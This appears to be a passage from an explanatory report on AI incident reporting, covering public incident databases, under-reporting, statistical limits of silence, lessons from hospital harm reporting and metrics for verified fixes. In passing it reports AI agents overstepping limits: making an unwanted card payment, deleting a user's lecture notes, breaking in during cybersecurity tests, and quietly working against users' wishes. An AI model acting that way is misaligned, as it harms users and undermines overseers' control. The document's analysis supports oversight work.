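The vendor should also test every later version of the agent for the same failure. It can reuse the shop's dummy-card test, in which the agent paid in 22 of 1,000 runs. If the next version pays in none of 1,000 runs, the vendor can be fairly confident that the rate has fallen from about 2 per cent to below 0.3 per cent. If it pays in 15, the drop could easily be due to chance.

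Finally, someone has to check that the promised changes were made. The web page for *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the status of each of the report's four recommendations. Three are open, with a date for the next update, and the fourth was closed in November 2025 without being implemented. An AI reporting office could publish a similar list at little cost.

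News coverage is a poor substitute for such a list. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents described in 9,705 news articles, but the articles include only what companies, courts, regulators and journalists made public. A company's announcement that it has fixed a fault is not evidence that the fix works.

### The public collections

Anyone can search the two best-known public collections of AI incidents, which gather their entries in very different ways:

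| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) |
| How entries get in | Anyone can submit a report; human editors decide | Software collects news articles; language models classify them |
| Size in mid-November 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1,828 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
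| Main weakness | Coverage depends on what contributors and editors look for | Duplicates, and articles that describe no particular event |

The AI Incident Database relies on a small group of people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors read about an incident in the news and submitted the article.

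The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models then examine about 1,000 events connected with AI and keep around ten, though the same page gives an average of 30. The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event.

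Some entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are not what most people would call incidents or hazards. In November 2026, it listed Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. It also listed a more useful case, in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit. The OECD fairly describes the site as a "media discourse monitor".

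Duplicates can distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of entries rose nearly tenfold, but four cases are too few to show a trend.

### What the news leaves out

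Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and tell someone who will report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If 70 per cent of events passed each filter, 12 per cent would reach the database, and if half passed each one, fewer than 2 per cent would.

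The incidents that reach databases are not typical of those that occur. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that news stories favour incidents that are new, emotive or deadly, and so tend to miss technical ones, such as an AI system quietly working against its user's wishes. It also notes that a report can take months to reach a database, and proposes searching publicly available material directly for such behaviour. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases that rely on the media over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

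News coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that public interest in AI will increase reports at first, but journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. If so, entries could fall while incidents rise.

Editors also affect how many incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the second batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through older local coverage. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Neither addition means that AI became more dangerous that summer. The Kosovo search was still worthwhile, because hardly anyone outside Kosovo had heard of those incidents.

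The best remedy would be reports from the organisations involved. In mid-November the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was Epoch AI's own account of the agents that had probed its website, but such entries are unusual. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incidents themselves. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped, partly because companies fear lawsuits.

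McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, since they already know how to share information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. This is probably the easiest place to begin, but it would leave out events such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no security failure.

### Why a count of reports does not measure safety

The number of reports depends on three things:

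**reports = events × share detected × share of detected events reported**

The table shows what can happen when they change.

| | Events | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| After the company improves its monitoring | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| After incidents double and staff become afraid to report | 200 | 20% | 25% | 10 |

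In the second row, the number of reports doubles, although the system is as safe as before. The company is arguably better off, because it now knows about 40 events instead of 20. The third row has twice as many incidents as the first year but the same number of reports. A regulator that rewarded companies for having few reports would prefer the third row to the second.

Even a perfect count of events would not show whether a system was becoming safer, because the count also depends on how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support. Such conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number in which people sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share in which chatbots responded this way therefore fell from 60 per cent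 to about 33 per cent.

These estimates are rough, mainly because they assume that every company's chatbot behaved like OpenAI's. Allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that use grew while the rate of harm fell at only 59 per cent. A developer needs the rate to judge whether its safeguards work, and a health service needs the total to plan for people in crisis.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. That proportion is no better as a measure of safety, because it also falls when newspapers write more about AI companies' share prices.

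### What silence proves

A developer that has received no reports may want to know how safe its agent is. If the chance of an incident in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 runs without an incident, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The developer can calculate this limit quickly by dividing 3 by the number of runs.

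This assumes that the developer would have noticed every incident. If it detects only 30 per cent of them, 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 900 runs with perfect detection, and the limit rises to about 1 in 300. The developer would need 10,000 runs without a detected incident to get back to 1 in 1,000. If it has no idea what share it detects, the absence of detected incidents sets no useful limit.

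Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how misleading a lack of reports can be. Before July 2026, the company had apparently noticed no break-ins in 141,006 runs. If it had been sure of noticing every break-in, it could have concluded that the rate was below about 1 in 47,000. Its log search found six, a rate of about 1 in 23,500, which is twice that limit.

The runs also have to resemble the agent's future work. Testing an agent three thousand times on a payment form gives little evidence of how it will handle a hospital's appointment system.

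### How much hospitals miss

Health care has some of the best evidence on under-reporting, because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' medical records. For *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (2014), Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years at a Swedish hospital. Two nurses searched each record for signs of injury caused by care, and a doctor confirmed the findings. They found 271 injuries in 960 records. Staff had entered only 17 of these, or 6.3 per cent, in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

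The hospital's staff filed 24,834 reports in those four years, and it had 128,100 comparable admissions. If the sample was typical, about 36,000 injuries occurred and staff reported roughly 2,300 of them, so about nine-tenths of the reports must have concerned something else, such as near misses. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 reported injuries, but it shows that a reporting system can receive many reports and still miss most of the harm.

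Other hospitals seem to be similar. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4 per cent of the events that this kind of record review finds.

American hospitals did better in a study by HHS OIG, which counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. HHS OIG identified harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and later asked the hospitals about 266 of those events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 per cent were missing from the hospitals' systems and another 16 per cent were unclear. The most common reason, in 46 per cent of the missed cases, was that staff did not consider the event to be harm. The shop's engineer could make the same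 mistake about a payment the bank reversed within an hour.

HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer. According to its report *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to an outside body, but they reported only five.

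Hospitals seem to miss fewer harm events than they used to. In 2012, HHS OIG found that they had missed 86 per cent. In the later study, the figure would be 65 per cent even if they had missed every unclear case.

Critics of reporting in health care argue that hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases but not its investigators, and that they became good at collecting reports but did too little with them. By the mid-2010s, falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the National Health Service's central system. A hospital learns little from its thousandth report of an ordinary fall, and could count falls more easily in other ways. If staff keep reporting the same problem, they are willing to report, but the hospital is not learning from their reports.

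The critics would use incident reports mainly to decide what to investigate, so they think a biased sample can be useful. If a hospital asks nurses to look out for mislabelled drugs, it will receive more reports of them. The hospital can't then compare the number of reports with last year's, but its investigators have more cases to work with. An AI office could likewise ask for reports of agents that act on live websites during tests, as long as nobody treats the resulting increase in reports as evidence that the problem has grown.

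In a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase draw a different lesson from health care. Voluntary reporting there left gaps and produced data that nobody could compare, so they propose combining it with mandatory reports and reports from the public. The two lessons are compatible, but an office with a small budget should probably hire investigators before it tries to collect everything.

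### Does reporting reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that incident reporting improves safety. In health care, researchers still had little after some 15 years and millions of reports. The injury rate at the Swedish hospital did not change significantly in four years, despite its reporting system and several new safety programmes. But there was no similar hospital without a reporting system to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether the rate would otherwise have risen.

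Incident reports have led to individual fixes in aviation, such as the clearer markings at Los Angeles airport, but flying also became safer for other reasons, so the overall effect of reporting is hard to isolate.

Fatal accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Airlines have about 12 a year worldwide. If a new reporting system prevented one in ten of them and nothing else changed, researchers would need about 60 years of data from before the system began and 60 from after to have even a 50 per cent chance of distinguishing its effect from luck.

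Research on American data breach laws comes closer to a fair test because states introduced the laws at different times. Identity theft complaints fell afterwards, but this may be due to deterrence rather than lessons learned from the reports.

AI incidents may be easier to study, since a developer can rerun the same task before and after a repair. The developer can show in an afternoon that the repair reduced unwanted payments in a test. It will take much longer to establish whether a national reporting system reduces serious harm, so for now its managers have to judge the system by whether each step works.

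### Measures a reader can use

Four measures cover most of the process, and a company can calculate them from records it should already have.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | The median and longest time from an event to its discovery | It gets worse when a company searches its old logs, which is good practice |
| Verified fixes | Reports that led to a tested repair, divided by reports that needed one | A company can decide that few reports need a repair |
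| Repeat incidents | Incidents with a cause that the company had recorded as fixed | If the categories are too narrow, nothing counts as a repeat |
| Outside reports | The share of incidents that someone outside the developer noticed first | It falls if outsiders give up reporting |

A company should calculate time to detection separately for incidents found through live monitoring and incidents found in old logs. Otherwise, a company that searches its old logs would seem slower than one that never does. For example, Anthropic's discovery in August of a break-in from January would lengthen its time to detection.

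When measuring fixes, it is important to count those that have been verified. Suppose 30 reports need a repair, the company makes 24 repairs, and someone outside the responsible team confirms by testing that 15 of them work. The company could truthfully say that it acted on 80 per cent of the reports, but only 50 per cent led to a verified fix. An auditor should also read a sample of the reports that the company closed without a repair.

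To count repeats, someone has to link each new report to earlier ones. The AI Incident Database calls an event a "variant" if its causes, harms and system characteristics are similar to those of an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds likely matches for the database's editors, and a developer could use something similar on its own reports. A repeat is more serious than a new fault because it means a repair failed or the lesson never reached the people who needed it.

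Outside reports also help a developer estimate how many incidents its own monitoring misses. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose monitoring finds 40 incidents in a year and outsiders report 20, of which monitoring had already found 10. Monitoring therefore found half of the incidents that outsiders reported. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 80. Monitoring and outside reports together identified 50, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

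The real number is probably higher, because some incidents are harder for everyone to notice than others. But even a rough estimate lets the developer fill in the "share detected" in the calculations above. The developer can get this estimate only if outsiders have somewhere to send reports and if it records who noticed each incident first.

The shop's payment would score well on the first measure, because the bookkeeper noticed it after 19 minutes. The agent's vendor would count it as an outside report, because its own monitoring had found nothing. The vendor could count it as a verified fix only after releasing a version that passes the test with the dummy card. So far, the shop has only taken away the card.
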